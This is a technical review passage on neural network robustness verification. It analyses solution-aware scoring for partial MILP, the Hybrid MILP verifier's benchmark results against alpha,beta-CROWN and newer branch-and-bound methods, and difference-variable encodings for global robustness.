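Liao and colleagues calculate which modes the later ReLUs take where the target neuron is largest, whereas GS relies on a guess. To bound a target neuron z from above, they first maximise z in the plain LP, which replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. The solution gives each neuron a value before and after its ReLU. Solution-aware scoring (SAS) measures how far each relaxed output lies above the exact ReLU output for the same input, then estimates how much of that excess reaches z.

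One LP is enough to score all the candidates for a bound, so scoring takes far less time than the partial MILP that follows.

### ReLUs just before the target

Let sol(n) be the value of n in the LP solution. If b is in the layer just before z and has weight W into z, its score is

SAS(b) = W·(sol(b̂) − ReLU(sol(b))).

The bracket is the excess that the triangle allows at this solution. If W is negative, a smaller b̂ makes z larger, so the LP sets b̂ to the lowest output in the triangle, which is the exact ReLU value, and the score is 0. If W is positive, the LP sets b̂ to an output on the upper line, and the excess is the gap between that line and the ReLU at sol(b). This gap can be anything from 0 to the triangle's largest gap, whereas GS always uses the largest.

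We can calculate the scores for the one-input network from the previous section, where p = v, q = v − 1 and y = 2.5 − 2p̂ + 3q̂. The LP maximum of y is 4, at v = 0. There q = −1, and the triangle allows q̂ = 0.5, where a real ReLU would give 0. The score of q is therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the score of p is 0 because its weight is negative.

For the lower bound, the verifier minimises y and reverses the signs. The minimum is −0.5, at v = 1, where p̂ is 1.5 instead of 1 and q̂ is exact. This gives p a score of 1 and q a score of 0. All four scores equal the true improvements, including those for the lower bound, where s_SR ranked the two ReLUs in the wrong order. SAS needs no separate bias term because the LP solution already includes the biases.

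### ReLUs two layers before the target

A ReLU a that lies one layer further back affects z through the neurons b that it feeds. SAS follows the change forward in four steps:

1. Replace the relaxed output of a with the exact one. The change is Δâ = ReLU(sol(a)) − sol(â), which is zero or negative.
2. Each neuron b changes by Δb = W_ab·Δâ, where W_ab is the weight from a to b.
3. The output of each b changes by an amount Δb̂, which depends on its weight into z and on its mode in the LP solution.
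4. The score is the resulting fall in z, SAS(a) = −(sum over b of W_bz·Δb̂), where W_bz is the weight from b to z.

The third step has three cases:

| Weight from b to z | b in the LP solution | Change in the output of b |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Any value | r·Δb |
| Negative | At least 0 | max(Δb, −sol(b)) |
| Negative | Below 0 | max(0, sol(b) + Δb) |

If the weight is positive, b̂ lies on the upper line of its triangle in the LP solution. That line has slope r = UB/(UB − LB), so changing b by Δb changes b̂ by r·Δb.

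When the weight is negative, the LP solution for b̂ lies on the exact ReLU. If b is active, b̂ changes by Δb but cannot fall below 0. If b is inactive, b̂ stays at 0 until b rises above 0. The last two rows therefore apply the same formula, ReLU(sol(b) + Δb) − ReLU(sol(b)), to each mode.

In the chain a → b → z from the previous section, with both weights equal to −1 and a = 0, the GS score of a was 0.25 whatever the value of b. Here Δâ = −0.5 and Δb = 0.5. The SAS score is 0 for b = −0.7, 0.3 for b = −0.2 and 0.5 for b = 0.3. These scores equal the true improvements because the example, like SAS, keeps the rest of the solution fixed. In a real network, the solver can change the rest as well.

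### Why the score is an upper limit

That freedom can only make the true improvement smaller than the score. Liao and colleagues state this as a proposition: for each ReLU a,

0 ≤ improvement from opening a ≤ SAS(a).

The left side holds because opening a ReLU never loosens a bound. For the right side, they construct a solution that remains possible after a is opened:

1. Start from the LP solution and keep the value of a and of every other neuron that does not depend on â.
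2. Set â to ReLU(sol(a)), as the exact encoding requires.
3. Recompute each b as a weighted sum, which changes it by Δb.
4. Change each b̂ by the amount in the table. It either moves along the upper line of its triangle or equals the exact ReLU of the new b, so it should still satisfy the relaxation.
5. Recompute z, which is now sol(z) − SAS(a).

Opening ReLU a therefore leaves a model that can still reach sol(z) − SAS(a), so the bound falls by at most SAS(a). GS, by contrast, can underestimate the improvement, and in the chain its score was sometimes half the true value.

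The verifier uses the proposition to save time. For most hidden layers, it opens a fixed number of the highest-ranked ReLUs, then up to three more whose scores are above 0.01.

### A condition on the stored bounds

Step 4 needs each new value of b to lie within the stored LB and UB. The triangle exists only between these bounds, and Liao and colleagues' algorithm also requires every earlier neuron to stay within its stored range. They do not check this condition in their proof. The condition matters only for ReLUs two layers before the target, because for a ReLU just before z they change b̂ but not b.

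The condition holds if the stored bounds come from the same relaxation. The new values in the layers up to b satisfy all the LP's constraints on those layers, so b must lie between its LP minimum and maximum. Looser bounds, such as those from interval propagation, also contain b.

Partial MILP stores tighter bounds than that, because it computes the range of b with some ReLUs opened. The verifier relaxes those ReLUs again when it scores candidates for z, so the new b can fall outside its stored range. The proposition can then fail, as the following example (not from Liao and colleagues' study) shows.

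Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and three first-layer neurons:

p = x₁ + x₂, q = x₁ + x₂ − 1, s = x₁ − x₂.

The second layer has the neurons g = q̂, k = ŝ and h = q̂ − p̂, and the target is z = ĝ + k̂ + ĥ. Since q is always smaller than p, h is never positive. The LP gives h an upper bound of 0.5, but opening q lowers this bound to 0. Partial MILP stores the new bound, so the ReLU of h is now stable and outputs 0.

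The LP maximum of z is 2.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where ŝ = 2 and q̂ = 0.5. At that input p is 0, but the constraint h ≤ 0 forces p̂ to be at least 0.5, which the triangle relaxation allows. SAS gives p a score of 0 because p is connected to z only through h, whose output cannot change.

Opening p still improves the bound, even though its score is 0. With p̂ = 0 at that input, h would be 0.5, above its stored limit, so the solver has to reduce q̂ or move to another input. The maximum falls by about 0.17, to 7/3.

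Partial MILP is sound for any choice of ReLUs, so this does not affect soundness. But it means a low score two layers back is strong evidence, not proof, that a ReLU is unimportant. Nobody appears to have measured how often tightened bounds cause such errors.

### Gains that need two ReLUs

Even where the proposition holds, it covers only one opened ReLU at a time. Another constructed example shows why this matters. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], let u = x₁ + x₂ + 1, and let the target be

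z = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u).

The last two terms have negative weights, so the LP treats them exactly, and together they equal −|u|. The LP can raise the first two to their upper lines, (x₁ + 1)/2 and (x₂ + 1)/2, which add up to (u + 1)/2. It therefore maximises (u + 1)/2 − |u|, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when u = 0, at every point on the line segment from (−1, 0) to (0, −1).

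| Opened ReLUs | Maximum of z |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁) | 0.5, at (−1, 0) |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0.5, at (0, −1) |
| Both | 0 |

If only ReLU(x₁) is encoded exactly, the solver moves to (−1, 0), where relaxing ReLU(x₁) would cause no error anyway, and uses the relaxation error of ReLU(x₂) instead. The same happens with the roles swapped if only ReLU(x₂) is encoded exactly. The error is removed only when both are encoded exactly.

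Suppose the LP solver returns the point (0, −1). ReLU(x₁) then gets a score of 0.5 and ReLU(x₂) a score of 0. Both scores agree with the proposition, since opening either ReLU alone does not improve the bound. A zero score only rules out an improvement from opening that ReLU alone. Opening both ReLUs here improves the bound from 0.5 to 0, which a verifier would miss if it discarded ReLU(x₂) because of its zero score.

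The scores also depend on which of several equally good solutions the solver returns. At (−1, 0) the two scores swap, and at (−0.5, −0.5) each ReLU gets 0.25.

The proof does extend to sets of ReLUs that are all in the layer just before the target. Replacing all their outputs with exact values at once lowers z by the sum of their scores, so opening the whole set cannot improve the bound by more than that sum. If all the scores are 0, opening the set therefore gives no gain. In this example the sum is 0.5, which equals the joint gain.

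Even this limit does not hold across two layers. When both weights in the chain are 1 and the LP solution has a = 0 and b = 0.5, SAS scores a and b at 0.25 each, but opening both improves the bound by 0.75, which is more than the two scores combined.

Rescoring after opening each ReLU would fix the first example. Once ReLU(x₁) is exact, the only maximum is at (−1, 0), where ReLU(x₂) scores 0.5. But every new round would have to solve a MILP instead of an LP, and the rounds could not run in parallel.

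BaB verifiers face the same difficulty with splits. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a neuron that looks promising on local information may lead to poor progress later, while one that looks less promising may prove useful only after several splits. In the first five rounds of the search only, their method simulates two levels of splits for each of 15 candidates before choosing one. FSB simulates only one level.

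In α,β-CROWN, the gain was mostly in speed. On the CNN-B-Adv instances that needed BaB, both methods solved 47, and the average time fell from 19.8 to 16.5 seconds. Over all six networks in that comparison, looking two levels ahead solved only two more instances than FSB. Joint effects therefore seem to slow BaB somewhat but prevent few proofs. They may hurt partial MILP more, because it cannot add a missing ReLU while a MILP is running. Liao and colleagues' verifier partly compensates for this in the output layer of convolutional networks, where it can enlarge the set to as many as 300 ReLUs if the first result is not good enough.

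### The scores compared on CNN-B-Adv

Liao and colleagues compared the rankings on the classifier CNN-B-Adv, using one CIFAR-10 image (number 85). They opened between 0 and 30 ReLUs per target and measured the average uncertainty over the fourth-layer neurons. SAS gave the tightest bounds, followed by GS (in its s_FSB version), then their simplified version of Huang and colleagues' rule, then a random choice.

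| Ranking | ReLUs needed | SAS needed, for the same uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GS | 22 | 10 |
| Huang and colleagues' rule, simplified | 24 | 4 |

Reducing the number of binary variables from 22 to 10 divides the worst-case number of mode combinations by about 4,000, and reducing it from 24 to 4 divides it by about a million.

The sixfold advantage over the simplified rule comes partly from a wider choice of layers as well as from better scoring. The simplified rule can open ReLUs only in the layer just before the target, while SAS and GS can also choose from the layer before that. Liao and colleagues say this restriction is why the rule's bounds stop improving at a fairly poor level. Comparing SAS with GS is fairer, since both can choose from the same layers.

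The evidence is also narrow. By the layer count in Liao and colleagues' settings, the fourth layer is the output layer, so the average covers at most ten neurons. They report a similar pattern for each neuron in the layer and for other images, but show full results for only one more image, number 37, where GS needed about three times as many ReLUs as SAS.

SAS also gave better bounds than GS for the same running time, though by a smaller margin than one would expect from the ReLU counts. Many of the ReLUs that GS chooses are irrelevant to the target. They take up places in the set, but the solver can settle them quickly, so they add little work.

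This also makes running times less predictable with GS. For the nine output neurons in one test on image 85, Liao and colleagues opened either 14 ReLUs chosen by SAS or 30 chosen by GS, which gave almost equal bounds on average. The GS runs took between 46.5 and 113 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 19 seconds, compared with about 13 for SAS.

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of irrelevant ReLUs among the 30, which varies from neuron to neuron. When many are irrelevant, the solver finishes early with a looser bound, as in the 46.5-second run, but when few are, the MILP has close to 30 difficult binary variables and takes much longer. SAS chooses mostly relevant ReLUs, so the number of opened ReLUs is a better guide to the running time, which makes it easier to decide in advance how many to open.

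### A good set but a poor branching order

SAS does worse at ordering the opened ReLUs for Gurobi's branch-and-bound search, as the test mentioned in the previous section shows. Liao and colleagues took the sets SAS chose for image 85 and compared fixed branching orders from SAS and GS with Gurobi's own order, which adapts to each branch. The distance in the table is how far the final bound was from a proof, so lower is better.

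| ReLUs opened | Time, GS order | Distance, GS order | Time, SAS order | Distance, SAS order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 251 s | 0.384 | 448 s | 0.384 |
| 50 | 253 s | 0.368 | 759 s | 0.368 |
| 55 | 270 s | 0.342 | 971 s | 0.365 |
| 60 | 281 s | 0.315 | 971 s | 0.355 |

With 60 opened ReLUs, the SAS order took more than three times as long as the GS order and gave a looser bound. The two SAS runs that took exactly 971 seconds probably reached a time limit before the search finished. Gurobi's own order took 306 seconds with 60 ReLUs, slightly longer than the fixed order from GS.

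De Palma and colleagues describe the ideal split as the one most likely to let the solver discard a subproblem, which keeps the search tree small. SAS can identify such splits only near its own LP solution. After the first few branches, the maximum in each branch usually lies at a different point, where other ReLUs have large errors. GS is less accurate at any one point, but its estimates do not depend on a specific point, so they remain useful in more branches.

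If outdated solutions are the problem, a BaB verifier could compute a new one for every subproblem. The general idea is older than SAS. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a verifier that simplifies the network. When a counterexample turns out to be false, the verifier restores detail where the simplification most changed the product of a weight and a neuron's value.

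*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) applies this idea to splits in α,β-CROWN. Its score, like SAS, multiplies the relaxation gap at one point by an estimate of the gap's effect on the output. The score counts only gaps below the upper line, because α,β-CROWN can already adjust the lower line. The method needs no LP, because bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the output, and the signs of that bound's coefficients determine the input that minimises it over the box.

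They show why it helps to measure the gaps at a specific point, using two neurons with equal weights and the ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. If the first neuron has the value 8 and the second has the value 0, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the neuron with the narrower range causes more of the error. This is a good argument against ranking neurons by the width of their range, but not against ranking them by their largest possible gap. That gap is 1.8 for the first neuron and 2 for the second, so it gives the same order as the specific point.

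As a better test, Li and colleagues ran an ablation that replaced the gap at the chosen point with the intercept of the relaxation, which for the upper line equals the largest gap. The mean number of branches rose from 8 to 11,385 on the Deep CIFAR-10 network and from 52,884 to 96,097 on the Wide one. The medians barely changed, so nearly all of the benefit came from a few hard instances.

Compared with the usual branching scores, the results were mixed:

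| CIFAR-10 network | BaBSR, mean branches | Li and colleagues, mean branches | FSB, mean branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
| Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |

FSB needed the fewest branches on all three. It spends more time on each decision, which made it slower on Deep (10.3 seconds on average, against 7.1), but it was faster on Wide and Base. Computing a fresh solution for each subproblem can therefore make a branching score competitive, but FSB's method of bounding both cases of a few candidates was a more reliable way to choose a split.

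## The hybrid verifier and its results on local robustness

Partial MILP has to bound every neuron before it reaches the output, even on an image that bound propagation could settle in two seconds. Liao and colleagues therefore use it only where a faster method has failed. Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, handles each image in up to two stages:

1. α,β-CROWN runs with a short time limit, which is 10 seconds for the four smallest networks and 30 seconds for 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv. It proves the image robust, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.
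2. If α,β-CROWN runs out of time, partial MILP bounds the network layer by layer. The image is proved robust if the lower bound on every margin at the output is positive.

This order suits a mix of easy and hard images. On the ResNet, α,β-CROWN settled the images in 2 seconds each. Partial MILP would need at least one solver call for each of the network's 107,496 ReLUs, which at one second per call would take about an hour and a half per image on 20 parallel threads.

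On a hard image, the first stage wastes at most 10 or 30 seconds. It also removes images for which an attack finds a counterexample, which partial MILP could never prove robust. Liao and colleagues put α,β-CROWN's best trade-off at about 30 seconds.

### How many ReLUs to open

For the five digit classifiers, the number of opened ReLUs depends on the layer of the target neuron:

| Layer of the target neuron | Opened ReLUs |
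|---|---|
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 21–24 |
| 4 | 11–14 |
| 5 | 6–9 |
| 6 | 3–6 |
| 7 | 2–5 |
| 8 | 1–4 |
| Output | 14–17 |

Layer 1 needs no binary variables because interval propagation is exact there. Over the remaining hidden layers, the number of binary variables falls with depth because the model for a deeper neuron contains more layers, which slows each step of the solver's search. Liao and colleagues chose the numbers by experiment so that every hidden layer takes about the same time. The output layer gets more binary variables than the last hidden layers because it has only ten neurons and its bounds determine the result.

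Encoding 48 ReLUs exactly for layer 2 should make its bounds exact or nearly so in a network with 100 neurons per layer. A layer-2 neuron depends on only one layer of ReLUs, and for either of its bounds, only the unstable ReLUs whose weights have the right sign can cause an error. There are probably at most about 50 of these. With 200 or 500 neurons per layer, 48 may leave out ReLUs that matter.

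Where the table gives a range, the verifier opens the last three ReLUs only if their SAS scores are above 0.01. Leaving out all three divides the worst-case number of mode combinations by eight.

The convolutional network CNN-B-Adv has more neurons but fewer layers, and its settings are quite different. The verifier encodes 200 ReLUs exactly for each neuron in layer 2, none for layer 3 and at least 45 for the output. For an output neuron, the solver minimizes the margin over the partly relaxed network. If the best solution found is negative, that set of ReLUs cannot give a proof, because the partly relaxed network contains a point with a negative margin. The verifier therefore adds ReLUs to the set, up to 300, until the best solution is about 0.1. The solver then tries to raise the proven lower bound above 0.

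On this network, Hybrid MILP is closer to the strategy that Liao and colleagues argue against, which is to solve a few large MILPs at the output. Its layer-3 bounds come from LPs alone.

Liao and colleagues also measured the time per solver call on one image for each network:

| Network | Average call | Longest call |
|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 0.41 s | 1.87 s |
| 5×200 | 0.75 s | 5.31 s |
| 8×100 | 0.39 s | 1.41 s |
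| 8×200 | 0.49 s | 1.63 s |
| 6×500 | 1.4 s | 3.5 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 1 s | 609 s |

On the digit classifiers, the limits on opened ReLUs work as intended, and no call takes much longer than the rest. The 609-second call on CNN-B-Adv is the outlier mentioned earlier.

### Results against α,β-CROWN

Liao and colleagues ran Hybrid MILP on the same 100 images per network as in the time-limit experiment. The table shows the share of images left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. Refined β-CROWN is the variant that solves full MILPs for the early layers before starting BaB.

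| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | could not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | could not run | 11% (417 s) |
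| ResNet | 0% (2 s) | could not run | 0% (2 s) |

Compared with α,β-CROWN, Hybrid MILP reduced the share of undecided cases by 37 to 46 percentage points on the digit classifiers and by 9 points on CNN-B-Adv. The largest reduction was on 8×200, from 54% to 8%. Liao and colleagues understate this reduction as 40% in their abstract and 43% in their discussion.

These averages include the images that α,β-CROWN settled in the first stage, so they don't show how long partial MILP takes on the images that need it. We can calculate that time by subtracting the average time of the short α,β-CROWN run and dividing the rest among the images still undecided after it.

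| Network | Undecided after the short run | Then proved by partial MILP | Time per image for partial MILP | Proved instead by α,β-CROWN with 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 57 | 44 | 69 s | 7 |
| 5×200 | 50 | 42 | 130 s | 4 |
| 8×100 | 63 | 48 | 85 s | 5 |
| 8×200 | 56 | 48 | 130 s | 2 |
| 6×500 | 51 | 41 | 760 s | 1 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 22 | 11 | 1,900 s | 2 |

Across the six networks, partial MILP proved robustness for 234 of the 299 images that the short run had left undecided. α,β-CROWN proved it for 21 of them when given 2,000 seconds. This is strong evidence that the method, rather than the problem itself, caused the stall on these images.

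On CNN-B-Adv, both methods took roughly half an hour on a hard image, and partial MILP proved half of the remaining images. The gain was much larger on the digit classifiers, where partial MILP proved at least three quarters of the images in far less time.

Elapsed time doesn't measure the amount of computation, however. Partial MILP used 20 threads on a 32-core processor, while α,β-CROWN uses more than 4,096 threads on a GPU. Liao and colleagues' machine had that processor and two recent graphics cards. The comparison would probably favour partial MILP even more on a machine without a good GPU, and would favour α,β-CROWN on one with a weak processor.

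Liao and colleagues also report that, on 6×500, partial MILP proved robustness at ε = 1.054 for the image that α,β-CROWN could certify only up to 0.0467. The 1.054 must be a misprint, since counterexamples for that image appear at about 0.11. The intended value is probably 0.1054, which would be more than twice the distance α,β-CROWN certified and close to the largest possible. This is only one image, but it suggests that partial MILP's advantage isn't confined to the values of ε used in the main test.

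### Refined β-CROWN

On the small networks, refined β-CROWN is a stronger competitor to Hybrid MILP than plain α,β-CROWN is. It left the same share of images undecided as Hybrid MILP on 5×100 and only one more image on 5×200. In Liao and colleagues' table, it took between 1.06 and 2 times as long as Hybrid MILP on the four smallest networks. For those networks, this contradicts their conclusion that there is currently no alternative to partial MILP for hard instances and that other methods are more than ten times slower.

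Both verifiers first compute accurate bounds on hidden neurons, but refined β-CROWN exactly encodes every unstable ReLU in the layers before the target neuron, which limits it to networks with at most about 2,000 ReLUs. A wider network needs more MILPs and has more binary variables in each. A deeper network also has more binary variables, because the model for each neuron includes all the layers before it. In Liao and colleagues' test on 5×100, encoding every unstable ReLU exactly took 3,300 seconds for layer 3 alone. Refined β-CROWN averaged 92 seconds per image on that network, so it probably stopped many of its MILPs before they finished.

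A partial encoding starts to help on the eight-layer networks, where Hybrid MILP left 6 and 8 fewer images undecided than refined β-CROWN did.

The close results on 5×100 and 5×200 also suggest that most of the improvement over α,β-CROWN comes from accurate bounds on hidden neurons, however the verifier obtains them. Liao and colleagues compared the SAS and GS scores only on individual images, so it is unknown how many of Hybrid MILP's 234 proofs depend on using SAS instead of GS. They also did not try passing partial MILP's bounds to BaB, which would combine the strengths of the two verifiers.

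### MN-BaB, nnenum and PRIMA

MN-BaB and nnenum, which also stalled in the earlier tests, did much worse than Hybrid MILP. With a limit of 2,000 seconds, the better of the two left 44% of the images undecided on 5×100, compared with 13% for Hybrid MILP, and 24% on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 11%. On 6×500, nnenum failed with a buffer overflow.

PRIMA, a verifier in the ERAN toolkit, tracks dependencies between neurons with constraints that each cover several neurons at once. Most of the PRIMA results here come from Wang and colleagues' tests of β-CROWN, which used the first 1,000 digit images or the first 200 CIFAR-10 images. PRIMA left 21% to 39% of images undecided on the four smallest networks, taking 159 to 395 seconds per image, and 27% undecided on CNN-B-Adv. Liao and colleagues ran it themselves on 6×500, where it left 64% undecided. Differences in images and hardware can hardly explain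 gaps this large, at least on the digit classifiers.

The comparison omits two important competitors. PyRAT, which came second in the 2024 competition, is not open source, so Liao and colleagues could not run it. They did not run GCP-CROWN either, but estimate its performance from published results on CNN-B-Adv, where it proved 48.5% of the images robust and β-CROWN proved 46.5%. This 2-point gain is much smaller than Hybrid MILP's 9-point gain, so they infer that Hybrid MILP is more accurate than GCP-CROWN.

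That inference is reasonable for CNN-B-Adv but may not hold for the digit classifiers, where GCP-CROWN's gain could be larger because its cuts work best on small networks.

### Newer branch-and-bound on CNN-B-Adv

A more serious omission is BICCOS, the version of BaB with inferred cuts, which Zhou and colleagues tested on CNN-B-Adv with the same ε.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) repeats the BICCOS test and adds another improvement. Each split during the search implies a linear inequality that the input must satisfy, and the method uses the accumulated inequalities to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. When there are too many neurons, it uses the BaBSR score to select the most important ones. Like partial MILP, it uses extra computation on the bounds of hidden neurons, but it does so inside the search and without a solver.

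The studies use different images, so the last column gives proved images as a share of those that could be robust.

| Method | Time limit | Possibly robust | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (Liao and colleagues) | 2,000 s | 62% | 42% | 68% |
| Hybrid MILP (Liao and colleagues) | none stated | 62% | 51% | 82% |
| β-CROWN (Zhou and colleagues) | 200 s | 65% | 47.5% | 73% |
| BICCOS (Zhou and colleagues) | 200 s | 65% | 54.5% | 84% |
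| BICCOS, repeated (*Clip-and-Verify*) | 200 s | 65% | 51.0% | 78% |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 200 s | 65% | 51.5% | 79% |

Hybrid MILP's result is in the same range as those of the newer BaB methods. Liao and colleagues' images are probably harder than Zhou and colleagues', because α,β-CROWN did worse on the former in 2,000 seconds than β-CROWN did on the latter in 200. Hybrid MILP may therefore prove slightly more than the newer methods, but nobody has run these methods on the same images.

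The difference in time is clearer. Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS averaged 7.7 seconds per proved image. If every undecided image used the full 200 seconds, the average over all images would be about 31 seconds, compared with 417 for Hybrid MILP. The hardware differs too, but probably not by enough to explain a factor of 13. BaB with better bounds therefore seems to be a good alternative to partial MILP on CNN-B-Adv.

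Giving ordinary BaB more time still helps little. In 2026, Davis and colleagues tested a recent version of α,β-CROWN on 200 CNN-B-Adv instances with a limit of 450 seconds. It solved 93 of them (46.5%), including any it refuted. Davis and colleagues used their own settings and got a result close to β-CROWN's in the table, so Liao and colleagues' settings are unlikely to have caused the stall.

BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify have no published results on the five digit classifiers. Hybrid MILP's advantage over α,β-CROWN is by far the largest on those networks, so they would be the best test of whether newer BaB methods have caught up with it.

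### Sample size, tuning and code

Each image counts for one percentage point, so small differences in the main table mean little. If the 100 images were a random sample, 11 undecided images would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19% for the undecided rate. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is more reliable than this interval implies, because both verifiers ran on the same images and Hybrid MILP includes a short α,β-CROWN run. On CNN-B-Adv, the long α,β-CROWN run proved at most two images that Hybrid MILP missed.

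Wang and colleagues' larger sample gives a rough check on how typical the first 100 digit images are. On 1,000 images, refined β-CROWN left 14.3%, 13.7%, 20.0% and 17.6% undecided on the four smallest networks, in the order of the table. On the first 100, Liao and colleagues measured 13%, 9%, 21% and 16%. The samples agree well except on 5×200, where the first 100 images seem easier than average, so Hybrid MILP's 8% on that network is probably a little low.

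Liao and colleagues took all the networks, and the single value of ε for each, from earlier tests of β-CROWN, so they did not pick them from scratch to suit their method. However, they tuned the numbers of opened ReLUs by hand and do not describe a separate set of networks for tuning. For the four smallest networks, they aimed for running times similar to refined β-CROWN's. They say that opening more ReLUs would reduce the 15% undecided on 8×100 but take more time. A user would have to find suitable numbers before verifying a new network, and the very different settings for CNN-B-Adv suggest that those for the digit classifiers do not necessarily suit other networks.

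For each call, the verifier adjusts Gurobi's time limit and the gap between the best solution and the proven bound at which Gurobi may stop. Both depend on how much the bound has improved and on whether the neuron might become stable. The paper omits the details of these settings, which Liao and colleagues left to the code they promised to release once the paper was accepted.

Liao and colleagues' paper appeared in October 2025 in the proceedings of ATVA, a conference on automated verification. In April 2026, its entry on co-author Kuldeep Meel's website had a PDF but no code. There appears to be no public repository or independent replication, so every result for Hybrid MILP comes from the people who developed it.

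## Partial MILP for global robustness

All of Hybrid MILP's published results concern local robustness. More than three years earlier, Wang, Huang and Zhu had bounded global robustness using small MILPs with a few exact ReLUs. Their method takes short windows of layers and a limited number of exact neurons from *Divide and Slide*, which Huang and Zhu had both worked on. The new part is how it compares two copies of the network.

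For a given input distance δ, the method looks for the smallest limit ε that it can prove on the change in the output.

### What separate copies lose

Katz and colleagues proposed an encoding that connects the two copies of the network only at their inputs and outputs. Wang, Huang and Zhu call it the basic twin-network encoding. It gives the exact ε if every ReLU is encoded exactly, but the bounds become very loose once the verifier approximates any of them.

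The two-input network from the discussion of global robustness illustrates this. With a hat for a value after its ReLU, the network is

p = v₁ + 0.5v₂, q = −0.5v₁ + v₂, s = p̂ − q̂, y = ŝ.

Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and δ = 0.1. Where all three ReLUs are active, y = 1.5v₁ − 0.5v₂, so moving each input by 0.1 changes y by at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. In every other combination of modes y changes more slowly, so the exact ε is 0.2. The inputs (0.5, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3) give outputs of 0.55 and 0.75, which differ by 0.2.

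Suppose a verifier decomposes the network, bounding the hidden neurons first and then using only those ranges to bound the output. In each copy, p̂ and q̂ lie in [0, 1.5]. These ranges allow one copy to have p̂ = 0 and q̂ = 1.5, which gives y = 0, while the other has p̂ = 1.5 and q̂ = 0, which gives y = 1.5. The resulting bound on the difference is ±1.5, which is 7.5 times the exact one. It is this loose because the stored ranges omit the fact that the two values of p̂ can differ by at most 0.15.

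An LP over the whole network keeps the constraint that the two inputs are close, but its triangle relaxations let the ReLU outputs of the two copies differ even when δ = 0 and both copies receive the same input. At (0.6, 0.3), p is 0.75 and q is 0. In one copy the LP can put p̂ on its upper line, at 1.125, and leave q̂ at 0. Then s = 1.125, and the last triangle allows y = 1.3125. In the other copy it can set p̂ to its exact value of 0.75 and put q̂ on its upper line, also at 0.75, so s and y are both 0. The LP therefore allows a single input to have two outputs 1.31 apart. Raising δ to 0.1 increases the bound only slightly, to about 1.34.

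Wang, Huang and Zhu print the range [−2.85, 1.5] for this LP, which must be a mistake. By their own figures, the LP keeps the output of each copy within [0, 1.44], so the difference between the outputs must lie within [−1.44, 1.44]. Their conclusion still holds with the corrected figure of 1.34, which is almost seven times the exact answer.

The same approximations add little error to a local query. Within 0.1 of (0, 0), the exact maximum of y is 0.125, while decomposition gives 0.15 and the LP gives 0.144. These bounds are close because each hidden neuron varies by only 0.15 in either direction, so its triangle is small. In the global query, the triangles have to cover the whole domain, and their errors are much larger than the differences the verifier is used to measure.

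### A difference variable for every neuron

The interleaved encoding connects the copies at every hidden neuron. If a neuron has the value x in the first copy and x′ in the second, the encoding adds the difference variables

Δx = x′ − x and Δx̂ = x̂′ − x̂.

Weighted sums are easy to handle because both copies have the same weights and biases. The biases cancel, so the differences in one layer are the weight matrix times the differences after the previous layer's ReLUs. In the example, Δp = Δv₁ + 0.5Δv₂, which lies in [−0.15, 0.15] however large the domain is.

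At a ReLU the relation is

Δx̂ = ReLU(x + Δx) − ReLU(x).

A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, and its slope never exceeds 1, so Δx̂ always lies between 0 and Δx. This means 0 ≤ Δx̂ ≤ Δx when Δx is positive, and Δx ≤ Δx̂ ≤ 0 when it is negative. The value of x determines where Δx̂ falls in that range. For example, if Δx = 0.15, then Δx̂ is 0.15 for x = 1, 0.1 for x = −0.05 and 0 for x = −1.

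On a graph of Δx̂ against Δx, the possible pairs fill two triangles that touch at the origin. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on Δx, with l replaced by 0 if it is positive and u replaced by 0 if it is negative. The smallest convex region containing both triangles lies between two lines. The upper one runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and the lower one from (l, l) to (u, 0):

l(u − Δx)/(u − l) ≤ Δx̂ ≤ u(Δx − l)/(u − l).

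Swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of every difference, so the true range of Δx is symmetric. With l = −u the relaxation becomes

(Δx − u)/2 ≤ Δx̂ ≤ (Δx + u)/2.

At Δx = 0 the true Δx̂ is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from −u/2 to u/2. For p the error is at most 0.075, while the triangle for p over the whole domain has a gap of 0.75. Only the first error shrinks with δ.

If every ReLU is encoded exactly, the difference variables are redundant, because the two copies of the network already determine them. They help when the verifier relaxes or decomposes the network, since it can then store a narrow range for each difference alongside the wide range for each value.

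In the example, decomposition now gives ±0.15 for both Δp̂ and Δq̂. The difference in s is therefore at most 0.3, and so is the difference in y.

The LP does slightly better because it also uses the connection between Δp and Δq. The upper line for Δp̂ and the lower line for Δq̂ give

Δs = Δp̂ − Δq̂ ≤ (Δp + 0.15)/2 − (Δq − 0.15)/2 = (Δp − Δq)/2 + 0.15.

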